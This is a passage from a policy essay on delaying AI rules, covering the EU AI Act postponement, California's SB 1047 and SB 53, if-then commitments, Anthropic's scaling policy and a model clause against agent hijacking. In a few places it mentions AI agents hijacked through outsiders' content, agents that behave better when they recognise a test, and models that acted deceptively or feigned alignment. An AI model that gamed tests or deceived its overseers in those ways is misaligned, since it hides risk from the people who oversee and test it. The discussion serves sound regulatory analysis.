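The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept those two dates but removed the floating start. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both worried companies wouldn't know when the rules would begin. In its amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliament also told the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the fixed dates law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have started.

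Both versions had the same final dates, so the floating start could only have made the rules begin sooner. If the standards had all been ready on 1 January 2027, the Commission could have started the hiring duties that July, five months before the fixed date. Fixing the date ruled out an earlier start but gave companies a date they could plan for.

The fixed date also creates better incentives. People whose employers will have to comply with European standards do much of the work on them. Slow work would have postponed their employers' duties under the floating start, at least until the backstop, but under the fixed date it leaves their employers without guidance when the duties begin.

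### Whether Europe's delay was justified

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that companies needed predictable rules and that Europe should make AI easier to use. Supporters of the delay have a good point about waste. A company that guessed what the law required in 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. The worked example counts that spending in K, the sunk cost of setting up the rule.

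In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. More than 120 civil society groups had already attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from fundamental rights.

The Commission did not do an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. It estimated that the proposal would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but it did not estimate the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented. It therefore didn't show that the delay was right, though it may have been. If each wrongly refused job or benefit costs a person €5,000, preventing about 87,000 of them, in a union of 450 million people, would be worth as much as the higher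 estimate. This comparison is rough, because the savings come from the whole proposal and leave out the value of useful products that might arrive sooner, and because existing discrimination law already prevents some of the harm.

Most of the Act still applies. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The 2026 regulation added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But lawmakers did not replace the postponed duties with an interim requirement, a lighter duty that applies until the main rule does. They could have required employers to keep job applications and scores, for example, as suggested earlier.

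Some effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. A system on the market before the start date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, and its developer may keep selling new copies. Hiring tools launched during the extra 16 months can therefore remain exempt indefinitely, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A similar exemption would be a mistake in the hijacking bill, because it would reward developers for leaving their oldest and weakest agents unchanged.

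### What California learned by waiting

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. He asked for an approach based on evidence and objected that the bill, by regulating models according to their size and cost, could miss smaller ones that were equally dangerous. Winter and Bullock give an example that supports this objection. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final base training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

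Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. They also warned that evidence of AI's potential to help people make weapons had grown since their March draft. Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, that September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
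| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main duties start | January 2025 | January 2026 |

California seems to have learned more during the year about what people could agree on than about the danger. The experts' new evidence suggested that the risk was growing, yet the second bill was weaker than the first. The wait also didn't solve the problem of smaller models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek's base model used about a thirtieth of that. The law does at least require a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update its definitions.

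SB 53 is still a gain, because incident reports may show whether stricter duties are necessary. But nobody has said what evidence would justify restoring the audits or the shutdown requirement, so that part of the deferral has no set end. California also lost a year of reporting that few people opposed on its own merits. Because a governor can't sign only part of a bill like SB 1047, legislators who expect a fight over strict limits on developers should put reporting duties in a separate bill.

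### Preparing to regulate without a date

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality", where "radical" refers to how much they want governments to spend on preparation while holding back stricter rules. They believe that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, so they would fund a potentially useful programme even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Their ideas include a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and consider even that far too little.

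Their example of a light burden is an abandoned federal reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also answer the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, arguing that powers to collect information are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the officials. That is convincing for reporting but less so for the audits they would add later, since an auditor can impose substantial costs.

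The strategy's main weakness is that it has no rule for when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need is clear, but they don't say who would decide this or on what evidence. Their own account of Congress makes this a serious problem. One reason they oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, is that Congress would be slow to pass anything in its place. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. A government could therefore have expert staff and good information but no legal power to act on them.

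A legislature can avoid this by passing the rule while it prepares and setting a later start date. Winter and Bullock might object that rules are hard to change once they exist. An expiry date would partly address that objection, as would a condition that starts the rule only if the danger appears, which they recommend themselves.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place once an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The main example is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may deploy it only if determined users reliably fail to get help with this from the model, and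 may store it only if terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

The European rules take effect on a set date, whereas the Commission's first version would have applied them once the fix was available. An if-then commitment takes effect when the danger appears, so people who disagree about whether or when that will happen can accept the same commitment. Those who think the danger is close expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come expect to do little more than testing.

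Testers have difficulty knowing when a model has reached the threshold. They can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask people without expertise to build a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Instead, they mostly use quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably safe, but testers can't tell from a good score whether a model is dangerous.

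Anthropic had this problem with the policy it adopted in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy partly worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost.

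In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

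Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

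That goes too far, because the promise did lead to better safeguards while they were easy enough to adopt. But Anthropic gave it up before it became hard to keep, and commitments that are hard to keep most need the force of law. A law that bound every developer selling in the country would remove much of the worry about competitors. It would not make the tests clearer, so it would have to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, and a legislature could require the same.

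People may also move the threshold once a model crosses it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a 2020 commitment to pause development if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done both, and the post concludes that companies should pause. One could reply that those models were too weak for their deception to cause much damage, so the 2020 threshold would have been too low. A legislature will probably hear a similar reply whenever a model crosses a threshold, so there is reason to set the threshold in law beforehand.

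### What to conclude from a missed date

A legislature also needs a way to revise its expectations when a fix doesn't arrive on time. Suppose that some advisers expect a mean wait of 2 years and others expect 20, and the legislature considers both equally likely. If the fix arrives at a constant rate in either case, its chance of arriving in the next two years is

½(1 − e^(−1)) + ½(1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 36%

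Suppose that two years pass without the technical fix. The chance of this was 37% if the mean wait is 2 years, and 90% if it is 20 years. The legislature should therefore reduce its confidence in the shorter estimate from 50% to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.90), or about 29%.

| Two-year periods missed | Chance that the mean wait is 2 years | Chance of the fix in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% |
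| 1 | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% |

In the worked example, a 20% chance of the fix was enough to justify waiting if the legislature could always act later. The legislature could therefore defer the rule and renew the deferral once, but it should not renew it again. If there was a 10% chance of being too late and a loss of 300, waiting required a 79% chance of the fix, so the legislature should not have deferred the rule at all.

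A missed date is weaker evidence that the fix is far off if the developers have nearly finished it. The legislature could distinguish a short delay from a failure by asking them at the start what they expect to achieve after 6, 12 and 18 months. It could then use their progress to revise its estimate of the remaining wait well before the deferral ended.

### The choices in drafting

The law should define the fix in measurable terms and say how much evidence is enough. The standard suggested earlier for the hijacking defence was less than a 1% chance of any success in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that an agent meets it, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes. That is more attempts than people made against all 13 models in the public competition, so testers would need automated attackers.

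It also matters who decides whether the fix has arrived. Developers have an interest in saying it has, and so may anyone who was responsible for producing it. Under the European floating start, for instance, the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were good enough. A public testing body would be a better choice, provided its budget was fixed and its income did not depend on how many agents passed.

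Without a backstop date, a deferral can easily become permanent. If the mean wait for a fix is equally likely to be 2 or 20 years, there is a 31% chance that it won't arrive within ten years. But a backstop is credible only if lawmakers would be willing to let the rule take effect. If the rule would ban every AI agent, developers will expect another postponement, like the one railroads got for train control, and won't prepare. Businesses should therefore be able to follow the backstop rule without the fix, even if doing so is inconvenient.

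The legislature should also decide who has to act to extend the wait. In Europe, the duties would have started unless lawmakers intervened. Lawmakers took almost eight months to change the date, and the Parliament's first vote on its position passed by 569 to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A legislature usually can't prevent a later one from changing the law, but it can have the rule begin if nobody acts and allow only a short, conditional extension, as Congress did when it let the EPA suspend the 1975 car limits for one year.

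Interim requirements should produce public evidence as well as reduce harm during the wait. If only the developers and the regulator have the test results, nobody else can tell whether a request for more time is reasonable.

### A model clause for the hijacking bill

Here is one way to write a two-year deferral. The numbers in paragraph 4 are examples, and a legislature should choose its own after consulting hospitals and security specialists.

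1. From 1 July 2029, no business may let an AI agent send out medical records or move money if the agent also reads messages, files or web pages from outsiders, unless the agent has passed the test in paragraph 2.
2. An agent passes if the Testing Institute is 95% confident that 1,000 attempts by attackers who adapt to its defences would have less than a 1% chance of hijacking it. If the results are inconclusive, the agent has not passed. A pass lasts for one year or until the developer makes a major change, whichever is sooner.
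3. From 1 July 2027, a person must approve each of these actions by an agent that has not passed. Developers must give the Institute access to their agents. Businesses must keep records of what their agents do and report every hijacking within three days. The Institute must publish its findings every six months.
4. Paragraph 1 takes effect early, on 90 days' notice, if the Institute finds that hijacked agents have exposed the medical records of more than 100,000 people within a year, or that more than a quarter of hospitals could not work for a week without such agents.
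5. Only the legislature may postpone paragraph 1. It may do so once, for up to a year, by a recorded vote. Before the vote, the Institute must publish a new estimate of the chance that the fix will arrive in that time, and of the chance needed to justify waiting.
6. These rules also apply to agents already in use.
7. Paragraph 1 expires on 1 July 2034 unless the legislature renews it.

This clause lifts the restriction separately for each agent that passes the test, so nobody has to announce that hijacking has been solved. The first developer with a good enough defence therefore gains an advantage over its competitors. If no agent passes by July 2029, a hospital can still let an agent read patients' emails and draft replies, but a member of staff will have to send the records.

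Paragraph 4 is an if-then commitment. If that commitment cut the chance of being too late from 10% to 5%, deferring would cost 14.49 in the worked example instead of 18.78, slightly less than the 15.2 for acting now. The 14.49 figure excludes the cost of starting the rule early because of a false alarm.

### How people could game the clause

A business could divide the work between two agents, so that one reads outsiders' emails and the other moves money on the first one's instructions. An attacker could hijack the pair as easily as a single agent that did both jobs. The law should therefore treat agents that pass information to each other as one agent.

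Developers could also submit an unusually cautious version for testing and sell a different one. The Institute could prevent this by buying agents anonymously. To catch agents that behave better when they recognise a test, it could hide some attacks in ordinary work, with the permission of the businesses involved.

Human approval can quickly become a formality. A clerk who has to approve 400 actions an hour will probably approve all of them, including the harmful ones. Inspectors could test for this by inserting a few requests that the clerk should refuse. If too many get through, the inspectors could require changes, such as a limit on how many actions one person may approve in an hour.

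The early start in paragraph 4 gives developers a reason to discourage reports of hijackings, especially if thousands of hospitals use the same agent. Whistleblower protection and penalties for suppressing reports would help. The Institute could also compare the reports with complaints from patients and banks, and investigate any hospital that reported far fewer hijackings than similar ones. A rival developer might try to trigger the rule by staging attacks, so the Institute should count only hijackings that it has confirmed.

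The industry's most effective tactic might be to do nothing, because the legislature would be under great pressure to postpone the rule if hospitals still depended on agents that had failed the test in June 2029. To make this less likely, the legislature could require each hospital to work without its agents one day a year as a drill. The drills would also help the Institute judge how dependent hospitals had become.

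Finally, opponents of the rule could cut the Institute's budget so that it could never finish a test. An agent with inconclusive results doesn't pass, so developers with good defences couldn't sell their agents for the restricted work and would have a strong reason to lobby for the Institute's funding. Developers with weak defences might lobby for repeal instead.
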